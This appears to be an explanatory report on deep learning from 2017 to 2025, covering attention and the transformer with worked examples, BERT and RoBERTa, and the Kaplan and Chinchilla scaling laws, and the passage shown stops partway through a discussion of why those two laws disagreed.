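# Major advances in deep learning from 2017 to 2025 and what their pace says about future progress

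## Where did deep learning stand in 2017?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas, on examples of a task. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers changed what these networks could do, or what they cost, through methods and results such as BERT, scaling laws, AlphaFold 2 and DeepSeek's low-cost training. This report calls all of them advances, though some may have had small effects. People disagree about how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power, and about what the pace of those years implies about future progress. The disagreement centers on a few ideas that were nearly all in place by the end of 2017, when machine translation was deep learning's most prominent use in language.

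### Networks, parameters and tokens

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A layer that turns 512 numbers into 2,048 has 512 × 2,048 weights, just over a million, and a deep network has many layers.

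Training sets the parameters. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and predicts w × x. With w = 3 and x = 2, it predicts 6. The right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. The gradient, which is the slope of the error as w changes, is −16, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves w a small step against the gradient, say by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. At w = 3.8, the prediction is 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, for millions or billions of parameters at once. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the gradients together by working from the error back through the layers.

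A program first has to turn text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The system described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) splits a headline that begins "Jet makers feud" by cutting "Jet" into "J" and "et" and "feud" into "fe" and "ud", while leaving "makers" whole. With 8,000 to 32,000 such pieces, it could handle rare words and names that no fixed list of whole words would contain.

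### Why recurrent networks were slow

Google's translator was a recurrent neural network, then the standard design for text. Such a network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. It computes the state at each position from the token there and the state at the previous position.

This design has an old weakness. During training the error signal has to travel back through every step, and it tends to fade. If each step passes on nine tenths of the signal, about 0.003 percent of it is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, dealt with this by giving the network a protected memory. In the version of the LSTM that Google used in 2016, the memory c changes at each step by the rule

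c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

where g is new content and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and its previous output. When f is near 1 and i near 0, the old memory passes through almost untouched, and so does the error signal. On artificial test data Hochreiter and Schmidhuber bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

The gates did not make recurrent networks faster, because the hundredth state still could not be computed until the ninety-ninth was finished. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, but a recurrent network has to process the positions in a sentence one after another. Engineers could process many sentences in parallel, but long sentences soon filled the GPU's memory.

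Researchers instead split the layers of a network across GPUs. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes an LSTM translator with each of its four layers on a separate GPU and four more GPUs for the output step. Training took about ten days. Wu and colleagues used eight layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, and split each copy of the network across eight GPUs. A layer that reads in both directions must finish before the next can start, so to keep training fast they used only one, at the bottom. Training the English–French model still took around six days on 96 GPUs. Slow training also slowed research. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) spent more than 250,000 GPU hours on several hundred runs to compare design choices.

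### Attention on three tokens

Google's translator already used attention, the mechanism that would make recurrence unnecessary. As it wrote each word, it used attention to take a weighted combination of information from every position in the source sentence. The form of attention that matters most today combines information from positions within a single text.

Take the three tokens "river", "bank" and "flooded". The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what a token is looking for, the key what it has to offer to a search, and the value what it hands over. Let the query of "bank" be (2, 1, 0, 0). The network multiplies this query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products:

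| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| flooded | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to each score and divides each result by the total, here 11.11, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, about (7.1, 2.9). The token's own value was (0, 10), but its new vector comes mostly from "river", which is how a network can distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money.

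"River" and "flooded" have queries of their own, and no token has to wait for another's result. Stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and the whole operation becomes one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of a key, which is 4 in the example. The division matters because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards giving one token all the weight. At that extreme the gradients become tiny and learning stalls. Even with keys this short, the weight of "river" in the example would be 0.87 without the division.

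### What the transformer added

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed recurrence and kept attention. Its transformer has six layers that process the source sentence and six that generate the translation. Each layer applies attention, then runs a small two-step network on each position separately. Attention runs in eight parallel heads, each with its own learned matrices, because a single set of weights would blur together the different relations a word can have. A version with one head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting on BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

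Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues had to add to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that marks its position. They also had to prevent the half of the network that writes the output from using words it has yet to predict. They set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. With this mask, the network can be trained to predict every word of a known translation simultaneously, because the correct earlier words are already available. This speeds up only training, since the finished model still writes new text one token at a time.

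The drawback is that attention compares every token with every other. For n tokens with vectors of length d, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token text.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on two public translation tasks and scored it with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely short word sequences in the output match a human translation. In the comparison below, an "ensemble" is a combination of several trained models.

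| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (German), 1.4 × 10²⁰ (French) |
| Mixture-of-experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹, 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹, 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

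The result for translation into German is clearer than the one for French. In German, the base model trained for twelve hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system, including ensembles, using less than a twentieth of the best ensemble's training compute. The big model trained for three and a half days. In French, the base model scored below every earlier system in the results table. The big model's French score is uncertain because the abstract and the table give 41.8, while the text gives 41.0. At 41.0, it would still beat every earlier single model but not the best ensemble.

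BLEU is a rough measure of translation quality. Wu and colleagues had raised their French score from 40.35 to 41.16 with extra training, but human raters who compared 500 sentences saw no improvement. The 2017 paper's transformer design proved more lasting than its translation record, because it trained fast and kept improving as it grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs widened with scale. By 2025, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) described the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

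### Loss and perplexity

BLEU only applies to translation. For language models in general, researchers track the loss. This is the average, over all tokens in a test text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

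Perplexity is e raised to the loss, in this case 4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. On German test sentences, the base transformer reached a perplexity of 4.92 (a loss of 1.59) and the big transformer reached 4.33 (a loss of 1.47). Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, because a whole word is harder to predict than a fragment of one.

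A lower loss does not guarantee better performance on a task. Vaswani and colleagues trained their models to be slightly less certain than the data warranted. Without that adjustment, the base model's perplexity improved from 4.92 to 4.67, but its BLEU score on the same sentences fell from 25.8 to 25.3.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a transformer a short rule gives a good estimate:

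C = 6ND

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, spells out where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4N.

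Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). By default, they trained for 250,000 steps with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens in total. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training the largest model on this schedule would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. For a model of that size with vectors of length 1,600, the omission is about 5 percent at 1,024 tokens and grows in proportion to the length. Published compute figures can also be off by a factor of two or so, depending on the counting method. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an estimate of each GPU's speed, and got 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for their big model. Applying the 6ND rule to their batch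 sizes and parameter count gives about 1 × 10¹⁹, counting only half the parameters for each token because a token passes through either the reading or the writing half.

### Pretraining and post-training

Translation systems in 2017 learned one task from pairs of sentences. Language models since then have mostly learned in two phases. In pretraining, the first and larger phase, a model learns to predict missing or next tokens in a huge body of general text, without being trained for a particular task. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Google's translation system was already trained in a somewhat similar way. It spent six days learning to predict human translations, then about three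 more on reinforcement learning with a score similar to BLEU as the reward. But both stages used the same translation data, so the first was not pretraining in the current sense.

The division now shapes how people teach the field and count the computation used in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cover transformers and pretraining in one chapter of their textbook, post-training in the next, and LSTMs in a later volume on advanced topics. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the 6ND rule for pretraining but counts reinforcement learning separately. Each token the model writes during reinforcement learning takes 2N operations for the forward pass that produces it, 2N for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 6N for training, or 10N in total.

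### Eight advances, 2017 to 2025

| Date | Advance | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Mixture-of-experts layers: each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks | Architecture |
| June 2017 | Training on human feedback: people compare outputs, and the model learns towards what they prefer | Training method |
| October 2018 | BERT: a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, then fine-tuned for each task | Training method |
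| January 2020 | Scaling laws: formulas that predict the loss from parameters, data and compute | Empirical law |
| June 2021 | LoRA: fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the large ones frozen | Training method |
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2: prediction of a protein's shape from its sequence | Application |
| January 2022 | Chain of thought: the model writes intermediate steps before its answer | Prompting technique, later a training method |
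| December 2024 to January 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 and R1: strong models at a low reported training cost | Feat of engineering |

The dates are those of the papers. AlphaFold 2 had already won a public prediction contest in November 2020, and several of the other advances were not widely used until years after their papers. The labels are also approximate, because AlphaFold 2 needed a new architecture and DeepSeek's engineers relied on mixture-of-experts layers.

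This list is selective, and another author could reasonably choose differently. It omits the transformer because most of the entries build on it. The mixture-of-experts layer is an exception, since it came five months earlier, from a team led by Noam Shazeer, who then co-wrote the transformer paper. The list could reasonably have included GPT-3 and the diffusion models that generate images. Gundlach and colleagues studied which innovations made training more efficient, and they examined activation functions, normalization, position encodings and optimizers, small components that are rarely listed as milestones. They also included mixture-of-experts and a later correction to the scaling laws, but not BERT, LoRA or AlphaFold 2.

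## What did BERT change?

BERT is a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018. Others had already tried pretraining one network on ordinary text and then fine-tuning it for each task with almost no new parts, but BERT popularized this approach. BERT's own contribution was to pretrain a transformer that uses the words on both sides of every position.

### Scarce labels and separate models

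Translation suited deep learning because people had already translated a huge amount of text. Most other language tasks had far fewer examples. RTE, a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500 labeled training pairs. Researchers also designed a different network for each task and trained most of it from random starting values. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pointed out that engineers in computer vision had largely stopped starting from random values and instead fine-tuned networks already trained on a large collection of labeled photographs.

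Earlier language systems reused pretrained word vectors, but these gave "bank" the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan". Three projects went further in the first half of 2018.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. Peters and colleagues trained them on about 30 million sentences, froze them, and fed their internal states into existing task models as extra inputs. This reduced the error on six tasks by 6 to 25 percent, though each task kept its own architecture.

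Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, fine-tunes the language model itself. They trained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target task, and then added a classifier. To keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned, they unfroze its layers one at a time, starting from the top. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labeled examples did as well as a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When ULMFiT could also learn from 50,000 unlabeled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labeled examples.

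OpenAI's GPT-1 followed in June. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it with one added layer per task. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. The paper also provided the best evidence for pretraining, before BERT appeared. Without pretraining, the average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9, and with an LSTM in place of the transformer it fell to 69.1.

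### How masked prediction works

GPT-1 uses only the words to the left of each position. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that this is a handicap when the whole text is available from the start, such as when a program searches a passage for an answer. But a network with attention in both directions can't learn from ordinary next-token prediction, because the token it should predict is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid some of the tokens and trained the network to predict them.

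BERT uses the reading half of the 2017 transformer, known as the encoder. Take the sentence "She poured the milk into her coffee":

1. The training program picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, here "milk".
2. It usually puts a mask symbol in that place: "She poured the ___ into her coffee."
3. The sentence passes through all the layers. Attention brings information from "poured" and from "coffee" into the vector at the blank, and a softmax turns this vector into a probability for each of about 30,000 tokens.
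4. Suppose "milk" gets 0.5 and "cream" 0.3. The loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and backpropagation adjusts the parameters to make "milk" more probable.

A left-to-right model would have to predict the next word from "She poured the" alone, and might give "milk" a probability of 5 percent, for a loss of 3.0. A masked model also spreads its probability over many words when the rest of the sentence gives few clues. In an example from the developer Simon Willison, ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, gives "gate" a probability of 2.2 percent and "window" 2.0 percent as the missing word in "He walked to the ___".

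The mask symbol never appears in the text users later give the model. To reduce this mismatch, the program inserts the symbol in only 80 percent of the chosen places. It inserts a random token in another 10 percent ("She poured the apple into her coffee") and leaves the original token in the remaining 10 percent. The model has to predict "milk" in every case. The mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. A model trained with the mask symbol in every chosen place scored 84.3 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and one trained with the mixture scored 84.2 percent.

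BERT had a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction. The model received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original source. It did in half the examples, and in the other half the second came from elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues hoped this would help with tasks that compare two texts.

Google trained BERT in two sizes on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, a size chosen to match GPT-1, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each model took four days to train, BERT-base on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-large on 64.

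### Fine-tuning with one added layer

To classify a text, BERT uses the final vector of a special token at the front of the input. A new matrix turns this vector into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. MNLI has three classes (follows, contradicts, neither), so BERT-base, with vectors of length 768, needs only 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights.

Finding an answer in a passage takes two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. If T_i is BERT's final vector for token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

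P_i = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j)

The model finds the end of the answer the same way, using the vector E. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of BERT's parameters along with the new ones. Adjusting every parameter became a problem only with much larger models, and fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on one cloud TPU. Google released the code and the pretrained models, so other groups could skip pretraining, which took far more computation.

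### Results, and what two-sided context contributed

GLUE combines nine language-understanding datasets. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and its second version adds questions that the passages don't answer. Its F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. SWAG tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence.

| Benchmark | Best earlier system | BERT-large | Humans |
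|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, official score | 72.8 | 80.5 | – |
| MNLI, accuracy | 82.1 | 86.7 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG, accuracy | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 (one expert) |

The SQuAD 1.1 record needed an ensemble of seven models and extra question-answering data; a single model with the extra data scored 91.8. The human figure for SWAG comes from only 100 examples. BERT also did well where labeled data was scarcest, scoring 70.1 on RTE, against 61.7 for the best earlier system and 56.0 for GPT-1.

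BERT differed from GPT-1 in several ways, including about four times as much text. To isolate the effect of two-sided context, Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT-base on the same data with the same settings:

| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
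| Also left-to-right only | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left-to-right, two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Context from both sides of a word helps a great deal with finding answers (SQuAD) and recognizing paraphrases (MRPC), but hardly at all with judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). A left-to-right model loses 10 points on SQuAD, partly because its vector for a token contains nothing about the words after it. Adding a bidirectional LSTM on top supplies some of that information and recovers 7 of those points.

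Removing two-sided context lowers the average score across the five tasks by 4.4 points. Removing pretraining lowered GPT-1's average by almost 15. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but pretraining looks like the bigger factor. Extra text seems to have helped little on MNLI, where the left-to-right version scored 82.1, the same as GPT-1, though on a different set of questions.

Larger models were also more accurate. Going from 3 layers to 24, with wider layers in the largest models, raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI and from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC. MRPC has only about 3,600 training examples, and before this, one might have expected a very large network to simply memorize them.

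### RoBERTa and the problem of credit

Within a year, several new pretraining methods had beaten BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) asked whether the methods themselves explained the gains. They kept BERT-large's architecture and masked prediction but dropped next-sentence prediction, picked new tokens to mask each time a text came up, used full-length inputs throughout, and processed about 8,000 sequences per step instead of 256. Then they trained the model for longer on more text.

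| Model | Text | Sequences processed | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, same text | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, more text, five times as long | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0, and 5.5 of those points came without any new text. Those 5.5 points can't be credited to the better recipe alone, because RoBERTa had already processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. Using ten times as much text then added 0.4 points, and training longer added 1.7. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained".

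RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, weakened the claims for BERT's rivals. The leading rival at the time was XLNet, which predicts tokens in shuffled order. Trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT-large, XLNet had beaten it by 6 points on SQuAD 2.0. RoBERTa, trained on comparable text, came within half a point of XLNet on that benchmark and beat it on MNLI and SST-2. Most of XLNet's apparent advantage over BERT could therefore have come from better training.

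Later work also challenged one of BERT's claims. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing next-sentence prediction hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues found that removing it left results unchanged or slightly better. They suggest that the original test may have removed the task but still given the model paired stretches of text. The evidence for two-sided context is stronger, because that comparison held the data and training settings fixed. A benchmark record on its own is weak evidence for a method when the new model has also had more training or better tuning. For example, reimplementing BERT-base with a tuned learning rate and full-length inputs raised its SQuAD 2.0 score from 76.3 to 78.3.

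### Why frontier models predict the next token

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which all later tokens are hidden. In 2018 and 2019, masked prediction was clearly better for classifying texts and finding answers. Yet GPT-type models, known as decoders, became the basis of frontier systems, mainly because they can generate text.

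A next-token model generates text by doing what it was trained to do, which is predict the next token. Adding a token doesn't change the vectors for earlier tokens, so the program can store and reuse them. In a BERT-type model, each new token can change the vectors of all the others, and the model was not trained to continue a text from only the tokens that came before.

A model that writes its answer also doesn't need a new layer or labeled data for each task. Radford and colleagues had already tried this with GPT-1. To classify a film review, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. A masked model can also fill in a single word like that, but the length of a summary or translation isn't known in advance, so there is no fixed number of blanks to fill.

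OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could answer questions, summarize and translate without any training for these tasks, though well below the level of specialized systems. OpenAI expected more compute and data to narrow the gap, and tested this the following year with GPT-3.

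Efficiency is a weaker explanation. In a 512-token sequence, a next-token model is trained to predict nearly every token, while BERT is trained to predict only about 77. But Devlin and colleagues found that masked training converged only slightly more slowly and almost immediately overtook left-to-right training in accuracy on MNLI.

### BERT-type models in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-type models as widely used in society. However, much routine work, such as finding documents for a search, flagging abusive posts or picking out names, needs only a label or a vector for each text. Small encoders can do this with little computation. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024), the announcement of ModernBERT, put BERT's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 68 million a month, second only to another encoder. Downloads overstate the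 number of users, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, but they show that BERT was still in use six years after its release.

Encoders also help prepare training data for the generative models that overtook them. *ModernBERT*, an article in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, puts the cost of filtering 15 trillion tokens of web text with a fine-tuned BERT model at $60,000, and estimates that a small commercial GPT-type model would have cost over $1 million. The source is secondary, but a large cost difference is plausible for models of such different sizes.

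Researchers now combine the two kinds of pretraining. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, with about 100 billion training tokens, next-token training followed by masked training produced better encoders than masked training alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit in further training of existing English and French ModernBERT models. Other researchers start from a finished generative model. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) turns Google's Gemma models into encoders and tests whether attention should run in both directions during fine-tuning.

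## What do scaling laws predict?

RoBERTa had shown that the same network could improve a great deal with more training. Scaling laws quantify such improvements by relating a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute. They predict the loss well, but they are much less reliable for predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor. For models with N parameters and ample training text, Kaplan and colleagues found

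L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The scaling law predicts a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the model to 3 billion lowers the loss by 5 percent, to 2.19, and each further doubling lowers it by another 5 percent. Plotting loss against parameter count on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, so a researcher can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to predict the loss of large ones.

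Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and compute:

| What limits the model | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Loss × 0.95 | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | Loss × 0.94 | about 1,500-fold |
| Training compute | 0.050 | Loss × 0.97 | about 1,000,000-fold |

The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. N excludes the tables that hold the token and position vectors, because the results fit the line much more closely without them. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. At about the same number of parameters, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

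Each law holds only when the other quantities don't limit performance. For example, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting. The laws must also break down at some point, because they approach a loss of zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off eventually but saw no sign of this in their data.

They also worked out how to use a fixed compute budget, and concluded that most of any increase should go into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so with limited compute it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. *Agentic Large Language Models* points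 out that this looks odd at first, because data has the larger exponent in the table.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, about 260 times as many as the default schedule for Kaplan and colleagues' largest model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the loss stayed close to the power law as compute grew by another two orders of magnitude.

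With GPT-3, OpenAI mainly wanted to find out whether a large model could pick up a task from its prompt, without fine-tuning. A prompt might list "house: maison" and "tree: arbre", then end with "bread:". If the model continues with "pain", it has treated the text as a translation exercise without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples. GPT-3's prompts usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. GPT-2 had scored only 4 percent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but OpenAI expected a larger model to do better because loss falls smoothly as models grow and tends to track performance on many tasks.

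| Benchmark | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone and beat a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. It fell well short of the same system on Natural Questions. It also did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

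Examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. On LAMBADA, the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. Some of the scores may be slightly too high, because a bug left parts of the test sets in the training data and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI analyzed the overlap itself and found that it made little difference on most benchmarks.

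### The Chinchilla correction

Other developers also built very large models and trained them on roughly as much text as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that all of these models were too big for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

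| Method | Procedure | N grows as | D grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at each budget | Train each model size for four different lengths, then find the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Equal-compute curves | Fix nine budgets, vary the model size within each, and find the bottom of the resulting valley | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | Fit one equation to the final losses of all runs and solve for the optimum | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

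All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Under a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger N means a smaller D, so one penalty falls as the other rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in N shifts both penalties by the same amount. At that point N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to the square root of C when α and β are similar.

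In practice the result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Hoffmann and colleagues took Gopher's budget as 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 69 billion parameters

and D = 20N ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had trained on about one token per parameter. By the same rule, GPT-3's budget would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

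Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in 4. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4. It also needed much less computation to run because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

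Besides differing in size, Chinchilla used a better optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone produced a clear improvement. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of size better. At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, near the size they recommended, and one of 4.7 billion, near the size given by Kaplan and colleagues' law. The two models had the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

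The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer costs less to generate.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Programs usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decline over 130 billion tokens in every run. When they measured the loss much earlier, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it needed to be. That made short training runs look less effective than they were.

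This plausible explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older law and then changed one part of the setup at a time, using more than 900 training runs. In the table, the best model size grows as C raised to the exponent, measured on one of their two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
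|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts from 0.84 rather than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw estimate was 0.88. They then corrected it to 0.73 because they knew that their batches, the groups of examples processed in each step, were too large for small models.

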